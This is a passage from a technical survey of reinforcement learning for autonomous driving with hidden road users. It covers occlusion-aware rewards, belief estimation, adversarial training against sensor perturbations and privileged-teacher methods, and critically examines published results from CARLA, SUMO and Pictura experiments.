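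Kamran and colleagues trained this policy in CARLA at an intersection without traffic lights, where an obstacle of random size limited the view. They compared it with a DQN penalised only for collisions, which received +1 for crossing and −2 for a collision. Both had high success rates, but the collision-only policy tended to drive fast towards the blind area and then brake suddenly. The risk-aware policy drove slowly more often and stopped less. It also succeeded more often in most of the harder tests, which included denser traffic, worse occlusion, noisy speed measurements and a sensor range of 40 m instead of 70 m.

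The collision-only reward may have made the baseline too easy to beat. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision, so waiting five seconds longer reduced the reward for crossing by about 10%, roughly the expected loss from a 3% risk of collision. A penalty much harsher than −2 might have made the baseline more cautious without any risk score.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) applies a similar idea to camera images. It trains a braking policy on 22,101 recorded steps from CARLA, without further driving during training. Software labels each step with a reward that depends on three signs of risk: a visible pedestrian, a zebra crossing partly hidden by vehicles, and a pedestrian who was visible in the previous step but has disappeared. The third sign lasts only one step, so a pedestrian who stays behind a van for two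 seconds stops adding to the labelled risk almost immediately, though a partly hidden crossing can keep that risk high.

### Estimating whether someone is there

A belief, unlike an imagined vehicle at the edge of sight, can account for how long the view has been blocked. Suppose a bus hides 60 m of road that was empty when last visible, and vehicles enter this stretch every 10 s on average, driving at 10 m/s. The probability that it contains a vehicle is about 10% after one second and 45% after six. It then stays at 45% as long as nothing comes out, because any vehicle that entered more than six seconds earlier would already have come into view.

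Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, trained recurrent networks to make such estimates. Their method has four steps:

1. Five networks receive the noisy observations and predict the positions of a car and a pedestrian, along with the probability that each is present. The networks trained on different parts of 3,000 simulated drives, and the differences between their predictions represent the uncertainty.
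2. A table calculated in advance gives the probability of reaching the goal safely after each action. It covers about 23 million combinations of positions, speeds and lanes.
3. The software removes every action whose probability of success is below a chosen threshold.
4. A DQN selects the best of the remaining actions. If none remain, the car takes the safest one.

In heavier traffic, the software evaluates each combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle separately, and uses the worst result for each action. It always adds a car and a pedestrian that it has not observed, so the policy never treats a hidden area as empty.

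In the occlusion test, the car started from rest at a T-junction while an obstacle hid an approaching vehicle. Position and speed measurements had standard errors of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, and the simulated detector missed 10% of visible vehicles. The full method had no collisions in 10,000 runs, which puts its true collision rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. It took about as long to cross as the other methods, all of which had some collisions. In a busier test with several cars and pedestrians, it was about as fast as a DQN without the safety check and had far fewer collisions. The rule-based drivers took roughly twice as long.

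The low collision rate depends on the simulator. Bouton and colleagues used the same traffic model to generate the training data, calculate the safety table and run the tests. If real vehicles appear more often or brake less than the model assumes, the table's probabilities will be wrong.

The method of Bouton and colleagues also assumes that the state will be fully known at the next step, so it assigns no value to actions taken to see more, a weakness described in the section on theory. They argue that this matters little because the car sees more anyway as it drives towards its goal. Their results support this for the T-junction they tested, but the wait-or-go policy of Isele and colleagues shows that a car needs some way of moving forward gradually.

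In the earlier crosswalk study, the car approached at 6 to 8 m/s and up to ten pedestrians could appear. Bouton and colleagues compared three methods. The first trained one DQN on the whole problem. The second trained on one pedestrian at a time and combined the results by using the lowest estimated return for each action. The third added a learned correction to that estimate. They trained many versions of each method and selected the fastest that had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The selected versions took 10.70 s, 9.65 s and 8.38 s respectively to cross, so the faster methods did not gain speed by accepting more collisions. However, some of these versions may have been lucky, and could have a few collisions in a new set of runs.

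### Fewer collisions, longer waits

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports more recent figures for a reinforcement-learned policy, tested only as a baseline for the paper's own planner. In the test, a car passes an obstacle that hides a pedestrian, who behaves in one of five ways, such as hesitating, turning back or rushing out at the last moment. Each driving system completed 600 runs.

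| Driver | Collision rate | Average time without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Same, but slows down at the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief-based planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The PPO policy had learned to hurry past the obstacle on almost the same path every time. This worked in every run where the pedestrian rushed out late, but it led to collisions in about 34% of the other runs. Having memory therefore did not make the policy adapt to the pedestrian. The result comes from one PPO policy trained by the developers of a competing method, so it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with a better input or reward.

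The belief-based planner does not learn from reward. It keeps a set of weighted guesses about the pedestrian and simulates possible actions against them. Chen and colleagues varied the probability of a hidden pedestrian that the planner assumes at the start:

| Assumed probability | Collision rate | Average time without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
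| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The first 0.7 s of extra time reduces the collision rate by 46 percentage points, while the last 0.9 s reduces it by only 7. A little caution therefore prevents most of the collisions, and the rest take much more time per collision to prevent.

Chen and colleagues also show that an incorrect belief update can remove this caution. In one run without their correction, the planner treated each frame without a pedestrian as evidence that nobody was there, even though the obstacle still blocked the view. Its estimate fell to zero, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The correction keeps the estimate from falling until the hidden area becomes visible.

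All five behaviours involve a pedestrian entering the road, so these tests favour high assumed probabilities. They do not measure how much time the planner would waste on streets where nobody is hidden.

### When caution stops the car

A common objection to planning for hidden road users is that the car would hardly move in a dense city. According to *Don't double it* (2026), early methods assumed that an infinitely long vehicle could come out of a hidden area at maximum speed. Parked vans create a similar problem, because the stopping formula allows only 6 km/h if a pedestrian could step out 1 m ahead at any moment.

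The experiments partly support this objection. In the tests by Kamran and colleagues, a rule-based driver that guarded against the imagined vehicle failed when the sensor range was 40 m, because the only safe action it could find was stopping. Suppose the speed limit is 30 km/h and the car needs 3.3 s to clear the crossing from rest. A vehicle 70 m away arrives after 8.4 s, leaving a gap of 5.1 s, while one 40 m away arrives after 4.8 s, leaving only 1.5 s. The rule requires 3 s, so the car waits for as long as its view stays the same. The learned policy kept moving because its reward penalizes a short gap but does not forbid it. The policy therefore lacks the rule's guarantee.

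One reply is to assume a limit on how fast a hidden road user can emerge. If a pedestrian has to walk a distance s from the edge of a parked van to the car's path, at a speed of at most w, the car can always stop before the pedestrian gets there as long as its speed is no more than a(s/w − t). With s = 3 m and the same braking and reaction time as before, a walking speed of 1.4 m/s allows 35 km/h. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), which trains emergency braking at an occluded crosswalk, has running pedestrians move at 6 km/h, which would allow 28 km/h. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* uses speeds of up to 2.8 m/s, which would allow only 12 km/h. The assumed maximum pedestrian speed therefore largely determines whether the car can drive at a reasonable speed. Extra space also helps, since at s = 1.5 m even a pedestrian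 walking at 1.4 m/s would limit the car to 12 km/h.

Some planners that do not use reinforcement learning reduce excessive caution in other ways. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks where a hidden vehicle could still be, based on what the car has and has not seen so far, and accounts for what the car will be able to see later. The car can then continue as long as it can still respond safely if a vehicle appears, which makes the planner less cautious while keeping its guarantee against collisions. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson) uses the known road layout to estimate the risk from unseen vehicles. In simulations, this reduced collisions by a factor of 4.8 compared with a baseline and made the ride more comfortable.

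Another reply is to train with hidden people appearing at realistic rates, so that the policy slows down most where they are likely. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) similarly attributes the excessive caution of worst-case methods to their lack of information about normal traffic. The simulators above do not provide realistic rates. In their crosswalk study, Bouton and colleagues gave an absent pedestrian a 30% chance of appearing at each half-second training step, which amounts to a 97% chance of appearing within five seconds. They expected this training to make the policy very conservative.

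A policy trained with hidden pedestrians at a realistic rate would have very few examples to learn from. If one parked van in 10,000 hides a pedestrian who is about to step out, a car that passes 200 vans a day will encounter such a pedestrian every 50 days on average. Developers could make these pedestrians 1,000 times more common in training and divide the collision penalty by 1,000, which would keep the expected loss from driving past a van about the same. But they would still need to know the true rate, which varies from street to street. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images and text could estimate it from the scene, for example by assigning a high probability to a hidden pedestrian when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk, but they have not yet tested this.

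## Training against worst-case disturbances

Adversarial training exposes a policy during training to the disturbances that harm it most, within a set limit. Developers expect a policy that withstands these disturbances to withstand ordinary sensor noise too. Unlike training with realistic detector errors or hidden pedestrians, the method does not require developers to know how often each occurs. In simulators, it makes policies much harder to mislead, but the evidence that it helps against ordinary noise is mixed.

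### A driver and an opponent

Adversarial training is a game between two players. The driving policy controls the car, and an opponent, often a second network, alters what the policy observes. At each time step:

1. The simulator passes the true observation o to the opponent.
2. The opponent chooses a disturbance δ, in which no input may change by more than the limit ε.
3. The policy receives o + δ and chooses an action.
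4. The simulator moves the vehicles from their true positions and gives each player its reward.

The policy and the opponent train in turn, each staying fixed while the other trains. If the opponent can shift a car's perceived position by up to 1 m, for example, it might learn to make an oncoming car appear 1 m further away just as the policy decides whether to turn. The policy then learns to wait for a larger gap, and the opponent has to find a different weakness.

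Simply disturbing the observations during ordinary training can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 on simulated robots, a standard test for reinforcement learning. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned a return of 3,168 after ordinary PPO training. When they disturbed the observations in half of the training steps, it earned only 174, even in tests without disturbance. When they disturbed them in every step, it earned 6.

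### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty, which they derive from their theoretical bound, measures how differently the policy reacts to true and false observations. Because the total variation distance in the bound is hard to compute, they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

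Suppose the policy's only action is an acceleration, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. The penalty for state s is then

max over ŝ in B(s) of [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / (2σ²)

where B(s) is again the set of permitted false observations. Training maximises the usual PPO objective minus κ times the sum of these penalties, where κ is a weight that developers choose. With σ = 0.5 m/s², a false observation that changes the average acceleration by 0.5 m/s² has a penalty of 0.5, and one that changes it by 2 m/s² has a penalty of 8.

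This method searches for the worst ŝ at each training step, so it does not need a second network. Because the gradient is zero at the true observation, the search cannot simply follow it from there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper bound on the change in action, using ranges for each layer of the network much as Everett and colleagues do. On a simulated humanoid robot, the penalty raised the return from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried, and from 5,271 to 6,624 without disturbances.

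### Learning the opponent

A policy that reacts smoothly can still follow a risky plan. A car that passes a parked lorry with 10 cm to spare may hit it if the measured position is wrong by 20 cm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, illustrate this with an agent that moves past traps on a grid. The agent's policy is an exact table with no neural network, but an opponent that shifts the agent's observed position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap.

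An opponent can be trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the policy's reward, without access to the policy's internal calculations. Against an ordinary PPO policy for a four-legged robot called Ant, the learned opponent reduced the return from 5,687 to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction. The strongest of the other attacks reduced it to 268.

Once the opponent is fixed, the policy's task is a POMDP, so memory can help. On the grid, a policy with memory avoided almost all the harm. The table compares the methods on two robots. Each cell contains the return without disturbances, followed by the return under the most harmful of six types of attack.

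| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty on action changes | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned opponent | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned opponent, policy with memory | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Learned opponent, memory and penalty | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining memory, the penalty and the learned opponent worked best under attack. Memory alone did not help, since an ordinary PPO policy with memory still fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. The penalty and the learned opponent probably work well together because the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while the opponent exposes risky plans.

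### Keeping collisions below a limit

In driving, an opponent that minimises the policy's total reward may not cause any collisions. Suppose a drive lasts 30 steps, and the policy earns up to 1 per step for speed and loses 1 for a collision. Without discounting, keeping the car stationary throughout reduces the policy's total reward by up to 30, while a collision that ends the drive at step 20 reduces it by only about 11. The opponent would therefore learn to stop the car, and the policy would get little practice at avoiding crashes. The alternative is to reward the opponent only for collisions, which makes the game general-sum, meaning that one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

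Constrained methods also train the policy itself by safe reinforcement learning. With an expected return J(π), an expected safety cost C(π) and a cost limit d, the usual way to do this is to solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

Training raises the weight λ while the cost is above the limit, so that safety counts for more, and lowers it towards zero when the cost is below the limit.

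He, Huang and Lv published a constrained method for driving in 2024. According to Fan, Wei and colleagues in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the method's opponent searches for the disturbance most likely to cause a collision at a single time step. They consider this too short-sighted, because a series of small errors can gradually put a car where it can no longer avoid a crash.

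### Attacks planned over several steps

Fan and colleagues trained their own policy for a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². It receives the car's speed and heading, and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles.

The opponent receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each time step, it chooses a target acceleration for the car, and a 50-step search finds a disturbance within ε that brings the policy's output as close to that target as possible. Because the opponent is trained by reinforcement learning, it can learn a sequence of disturbances that leads to a crash many time steps later.

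Two constraints apply to the driving policy:

- The opponent's network estimates the expected collision cost of each action. For the actions that the policy takes on undisturbed observations, this estimate must average no more than 0.01. The constraint is meant to keep the policy safe when nothing is wrong with its inputs.
- The squared difference between the policy's actions on disturbed and undisturbed observations must average no more than 0.01. This resembles the earlier penalty on action changes, but training adjusts its weight automatically.

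They tested each method on 200 drives at each disturbance limit. The table shows the success rates of five of the seven methods, in percent. Nearly all of the unsuccessful drives ended in a collision.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
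| He, Huang and Lv | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| New method | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

At the two larger limits, ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, ordinary safe reinforcement learning gives little protection, while both adversarially trained policies do much better. The new method's collision rates were 25.5% and 12.8%, respectively. Fan and colleagues report that it improves the success rate by at least 27.9%, but this is a relative figure, and the gain over He, Huang and Lv's method at ε = 0.05 is 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, the new method did slightly worse than three of the others.

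Both adversarially trained methods succeeded more often at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd. The larger limit permits every disturbance that the smaller one does, so a perfect opponent would do at least as much harm to the same policy. Either the policies differed between the two tests, or the opponent at 0.05 missed some of the most harmful disturbances. The true worst-case success rate may therefore be lower than 87%.

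### Attacks only at critical moments

In January 2026, several of the same researchers published *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more restricted opponent that can disturb at most five of the 30 steps in a drive. They argue that real safety risks are concentrated in a few moments, such as when the car enters the path of oncoming traffic. A policy trained under constant attack also rarely receives correct observations and may not learn to drive normally.

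At each step, the opponent decides whether to attack and what acceleration to aim for. It can take into account how many attacks it has left and what the policy would do without an attack. The target acceleration has no effect unless the opponent attacks, so the part of the network that chooses it is trained only on attacked steps.

Because the attacks are limited, at most a sixth of all steps are disturbed, which leaves too little disturbed data for training. Wei and colleagues therefore store disturbed and undisturbed steps separately and draw half of each training batch from each set. They also limit the average KL divergence between the policy's reactions to true and disturbed observations to 0.1. They average only over attacked steps, because the divergence is zero on all other steps and including them would lower the average.

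They used the same left turn, with 500 test drives for each trained policy. The table again shows success rates in percent.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| He, Huang and Lv | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| New method | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 |

Five well-timed disturbances are enough to make an ordinary PPO policy crash in most drives. The new method's collision rate was 3.7% at ε = 0.03 and 4.4% at ε = 0.05, but 38.7% at ε = 0.07.

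The comparison with other robust methods is less certain. The method of He, Huang and Lv succeeded in 98.5% of undisturbed drives in the 2025 study but only 81.7% in Wei and colleagues' study, so its results seem to depend heavily on how researchers train it. Wei and colleagues also left out Fan and colleagues' 2025 method.

To measure the benefit of limiting the attacks, they trained a second version of their method against an opponent that could attack at every step. The version trained on limited attacks did clearly better without attacks and under limited attacks. Under constant attack, its collision rate was 26.8% lower than the other version's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, as most comparisons in the paper are, the share of its drives that ended in neither success nor collision was about 33 points higher. Much of the reduction in collisions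 would then come from cars that did not complete the turn in time.

### Whether this protects against ordinary noise

If no disturbance within a given limit can reduce a policy's expected return below some value, random noise within the same limit cannot either. But an ordinary policy may do better than one trained against worst-case disturbances when the noise is random, because random noise is much milder. Suppose the acceleration depends equally on 26 inputs, the number in the study by Wei and colleagues. An opponent can make all 26 errors push the acceleration in the same direction, with a combined effect 26 times the largest effect of one error. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically only about three times as large as that of one error at its largest.

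The 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues give mixed evidence. The table compares an ordinary PPO policy to one trained with the penalty on action changes. Each cell shows the return without noise, then the return with random noise.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 2,101 | 3,705 / 2,710 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 3,007 | 4,487 / 4,867 |
| Ant | 5,687 / 5,261 | 4,292 / 4,986 |
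| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / 5,486 | 3,632 / 3,619 |

Under random noise, the penalised policy earned more than the ordinary one on Hopper and Walker2d but less on Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah it earned a third less, even though it hardly reacted to the noise. Some of these differences may come from chance in training. In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary Hopper policy still earned 2,915 under random noise with the same limit.

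Other studies also disagree about whether adversarial training protects against random noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines adversarial training with a smoothing method for agents navigating a grid. The resulting policy succeeded more often than ordinary PPO under Gaussian sensor noise. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) tested a leading method that trains against a learned opponent. Random disturbances reduced its return from 3,449 to 1,564 on Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 on HalfCheetah. Their own method, which does not train on disturbed observations, lost less than 2% on both.

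*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarially trained policies were less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes to the input across a wide range of settings.

For driving, Fan and colleagues added random noise with ε = 0.05 and measured how much it changed each policy's actions. Their own policy's actions changed by at most 0.15, while those of a policy trained with He, Huang and Lv's method sometimes changed by more than 0.2. They conclude that the second policy's robustness to chosen disturbances does not carry over well to random ones. If the actions range from −1 to 1, as in the 2026 study, these changes are about 1.1 and 1.5 m/s². The difference is modest, and Fan and colleagues did not report how often either policy crashed under random noise.

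Steady actions are also an unreliable sign of safety. In another of their tests, which made small changes to single observations, the TD3 algorithm produced the steadiest policy of the older methods, but that policy succeeded in only 5% of drives against the learned opponent at ε = 0.05. Belaire and colleagues give an example from a simulated highway where every policy scored about 22 points without attacks. One policy trained with a penalty changed its action in only 5% of attacks, but its score fell to 4. A policy trained by one of their own methods changed its action in 60% of attacks and still scored 20.

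Worst-case training helps against random noise in some tasks and makes performance worse in others. A driving policy therefore needs a separate closed-loop test that counts collisions under random noise.

### The cost when perception is good

Training for robustness makes some policies perform worse when nothing disturbs their inputs. In the first table of robot results, the penalty halves the undisturbed return on HalfCheetah. Wei and colleagues' policy completed every undisturbed turn but averaged 11.0 m/s, about 15% slower than PPO's 13.0 m/s.

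This loss of performance is not inevitable. Without attacks, Fan and colleagues' policy was only 4% slower than PPO, and the penalty improved the humanoid robot's undisturbed performance. Combining memory, a learned opponent and the penalty recovered most of the loss on HalfCheetah.

Belaire and colleagues reduce excessive caution by minimising regret, the difference between a policy's return without and with disturbances. As an approximation, they add up at each step

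R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a)

where z is the observed state, a is the action, and N(z) contains the true states that could lie behind the observation. Suppose a car's measured position can be wrong by 50 cm. Passing a lorry with an apparent gap of 30 cm then has a high regret, because the true position may mean a collision. Passing it with a gap of 1 m has almost none, so the policy has no reason to leave 3 m. A stationary car can also have no regret, so one version of the method weighs regret against the ordinary expected return.

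*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) instead prepares several policies and adapts its choice among them during use. It reports better results under conditions ranging from no attack through random noise to the strongest known attack. However, the method may need time to identify the best policy for the current conditions, and a car approaching a junction may not have enough time for this.

### Limits that match no sensor fault

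The driving studies apply the same numerical limit, ε, to every input, but that limit can correspond to very different physical errors. If the software divides distances by 200 m and speeds by 15 m/s, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 10 m in distance but only 0.75 m/s in speed. The opponent can also combine errors in ways that a sensor would not, such as making one vehicle appear nearer and the one beside it further away at every critical moment. Like Gaussian noise, however, it cannot hide a vehicle or add a false one.

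Developers could use measurements from their sensors to set a separate disturbance limit for each input. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a method for training with physically interpretable disturbances. A more realistic opponent could choose among the errors that a fitted perception error model can produce, including missed and false objects. Hanselmann and colleagues searched for harmful errors in this way, but only to test an imitation-learned planner.

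### Tests against the opponent used in training

Both left-turn studies mainly test policies against the type of opponent that their own method uses in training. This favours the new method, since the policies it is compared with were trained against other attacks or none. Belaire and colleagues point out that training against a known opponent can leave a policy vulnerable to a new one.

Testing with many kinds of attack reduces this problem. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked each policy with hundreds of separately prepared opponents and reported the lowest return. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) trains policies using beliefs about the true state behind a disturbed observation. It tests them against both single-step attacks and opponents that plan ahead, on benchmarks that include simulated highway driving. Such tests still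 cannot rule out a more harmful attack that was not tried.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes these empirical defences from certification, which gives a theoretical guarantee of performance under disturbances. Like Everett and colleagues' bounds on actions, this guarantee covers every attack within its assumptions, including unknown ones.

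Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* that most adversarial tests of driving policies also take place in simulation. They used recordings from real intersections instead, but their policies learned by imitation and did not control a car during the tests. Their results therefore cannot show whether adversarial training makes a reinforcement-learned policy safer on the road.

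## Training with information the car will not have

A simulator contains the position of every hidden pedestrian. Developers can use this information during training even though the finished policy has to drive without it. They can train a privileged teacher, a policy that receives the simulator's exact data, and have a camera-based student copy its actions. They can also give the exact data only to the critic, the network that estimates returns during training. A third option is to withhold the data from both the policy and the critic, and train the policy by reinforcement learning on rendered camera images. The choice matters most where something blocks the view, because a teacher that knows what is behind a van has no reason to slow down and look.

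### Copying a privileged teacher

*Learning by Cheating*, published by Chen, Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl in 2019, gave this approach its name. It works in four steps:

1. Developers build a teacher that receives exact positions, speeds and map data. It can follow hand-written rules or learn to drive itself.
2. A car drives through the simulator, which stores what the student's sensors would show at each moment, together with the teacher's action.
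3. The student learns to predict the teacher's action from the sensor data.
4. Developers discard the teacher and use only the student.

In Roach (2021), the teacher learned by reinforcement learning from an exact bird's-eye-view map, and a student with a single camera learned to imitate the teacher. Such a student is an imitation-learned policy, even though its teacher learned from reward.

The approach divides a hard problem into two easier ones. The teacher learns quickly because its input is small and exact. The student is given the correct action for every image, so it does not have to work out which of its actions led to a crash. This works as long as the student's sensors show the reason for each of the teacher's actions.

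The student's images do not always show what the teacher knows. Suppose that a pedestrian stands behind a parked van in 5% of approaches and always steps out. The teacher knows when the pedestrian is there, so it stops in those cases and drives on in the rest. The student sees the same image either way. If the student learns to stop as often as the teacher does, it drives on 95% of the time and hits the pedestrian in 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% of approaches. It also stops unnecessarily in another 4.75%.

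For illustration, the table assigns penalties to the outcomes.

| Action near the van | Penalty with a pedestrian (5%) | Penalty without one (95%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Stop and wait | 2 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Slow down and look | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |

The teacher's average penalty is 0.1, because it always picks the better of the first two actions. The student's is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 9.6 ≈ 5.2. Slowing down to look would reduce this to 1.1, but the teacher never needs to, so the student has no example to copy.

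Other ways of copying the teacher have the same problem. A student that always takes the teacher's most frequent action drives on every time and hits the pedestrian in 5% of approaches. If the teacher passes at 50 km/h when the van hides no one and stops otherwise, a student that predicts the teacher's average speed passes every van at 47.5 km/h. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the lower speed shortens the stopping distance only from 19 m to 17 m.

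More training data only makes the student's copy of these frequencies more accurate. DAgger, in which the teacher supplies the correct action for situations the student gets into, does not help much either. If the student slows down beside an empty van, the teacher's action is to speed up again. When a pedestrian steps out in front of a fast student, the teacher's action is to brake, which is correct but may be too late.

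### A critic that receives the true state

In PPO, the critic runs only during training, so it can receive information that the car will not have. Researchers call this an asymmetric critic. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy receives only the sensor data and chooses an action.
2. The simulator calculates the result from the true positions.
3. The critic receives the true state, including any hidden pedestrian, and estimates the return.
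4. PPO compares the actual return with this estimate and updates the policy as usual.

Suppose the policy drives on in half of its approaches to the van and slows down in the other half. A critic whose input includes whether a pedestrian is there predicts an average penalty of 51.5 when one is and 0.5 when nobody is. Slowing down is therefore better than predicted by 48.5 in the first case and worse by 0.5 in the second. Averaged over all approaches, its advantage is 0.05 × 48.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.95, so training makes slowing down more likely. The policy cannot slow down only when a pedestrian is there, because its own input does not show whether one is.

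A critic that receives only the image predicts a penalty of 3.05 on every approach. The average advantage of slowing down is again 3.05 − 1.1 = 1.95, but individual results are noisier. Driving on past an empty van turns out 3.05 better than predicted, and a collision almost 97 worse. With the better-informed critic, these figures are 0.5 and 48.5. In this example, the better-informed critic halves the variance of the training updates, so the policy needs about half as many approaches to learn the same thing.

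If the policy has memory, the critic needs the policy's past observations as well as the true state. Suppose that a car moves left, detects that nobody is behind a van, and returns to its lane. Every vehicle is then where it would have been if the car had not looked. A critic that receives only the true state therefore estimates the same return whether or not the car looked, and gives the policy no credit for looking.

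### Reinforcement learning on the sensor view

The policy and the critic can also both learn from what the sensors show. The simulator renders the view from each car, and the policy chooses an action based on that view. The simulator still calculates the reward from the true positions, so hitting a pedestrian who was out of sight is penalized in full. The policy eventually learns to slow down near the van, because doing so has the lowest average penalty.

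Training a policy on rendered images requires a simulator that places pedestrians behind vans, where the camera cannot see them. Rendering is slow, and learning is harder than on object lists because the policy has to learn to recognise pedestrians and to brake for them at the same time, from the reward alone.

### LEAD

Developers who want to keep a teacher can instead restrict what it knows. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, did this with PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for CARLA that brakes when exact data predict a collision. They made two kinds of change:

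- To limit what the teacher can see, they removed road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and took weather and time of day into account. They also capped the teacher's speed at that of nearby traffic, because the student often cannot see a speed limit sign.
- To make the teacher rely less on exact measurements, they had it brake near visible hazards even without a predicted collision and drive more slowly at night or in heavy rain. When it turned across traffic, it treated oncoming vehicles as larger than they were.

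The second kind of change matters because a teacher with exact data can drive safely with very small margins. If the teacher stops 0.5 m behind a stationary car and the student aims for the same point with a standard error of 1 m, the student hits the car 31% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same camera and lidar student on equal amounts of data from each teacher. On 36 routes of about 2 km, switching to the restricted teacher raised the student's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On 220 routes of about 150 m, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The gain was probably larger on the long routes because the score multiplies penalties, so frequent errors reduce it much more on a long route. Each score is an average over three trained students.

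The restrictions hardly changed the teacher's own scores, which stayed at 73 on the long routes and fell from 97.0 to 96.8 on the short ones. The student therefore improved because the restricted teacher was easier to imitate, not because the teacher drove better.

Since Nguyen and colleagues tested all these changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing unseen road users and how much from driving more cautiously. They also leave open whether the approach works with teachers that learn to drive. The results are for imitation learning, but they are relevant to teachers trained by reinforcement learning because the student copies such teachers in the same way.

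Nguyen and colleagues' best student reached 62 on the long routes with a better network, more data and more sensors. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of behaviour cloning and suggest trying DAgger or reinforcement learning next.

### Pictura

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called Alberti by self-play directly on rendered images, without a teacher. They used ordinary PPO, and the critic received the same images as the policy.

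The simulator, also called Pictura, draws what four cameras on each car would show, ten times per simulated second. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appear as boxes in different colours, shaded to show their direction and distance. Walls and parked cars block the view, and a traffic light is visible only from the road it controls. The images have no textures, shadows or weather, and each is 96 × 54 pixels. The side cameras point 55° away from the front camera and their views overlap its view, so a pedestrian half a metre wide is at most about one pixel wide at 50 m.

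The scenes are simple enough for Pictura to draw on the same processor cores that run the neural network. It draws 2 million images per second on one H100 graphics processor, enough for 500,000 agent-steps. Drawing takes about 10% of training time.

Alberti trained for 50 billion agent-steps, or about 35 million km, on eight CARLA maps. The simulator's peak training speed at this image size was about 1.3 million agent-steps per second on 32 H100s, so the whole run would take about 11 hours at that speed.

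Yin and colleagues compared Alberti with two policies that received object-level input and had the same network size and number of training steps as Alberti. One received the same inputs as GIGAFLOW. For the other, they removed other vehicles' speeds, the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, because a single camera image does not contain these values. This made the comparison fairer in terms of measurements, but they do not list hidden road users among the removed inputs, so the second policy apparently still received vehicles that a camera could not see.

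### Pictura's results on the training maps

The first test used new five-minute scenarios on the training maps. The table shows the results in medium traffic. The first three columns give the percentage of vehicles that committed each infraction at least once.

| Policy | Collision | Left the road | Ran a red light | Goals reached per vehicle | km per infraction |
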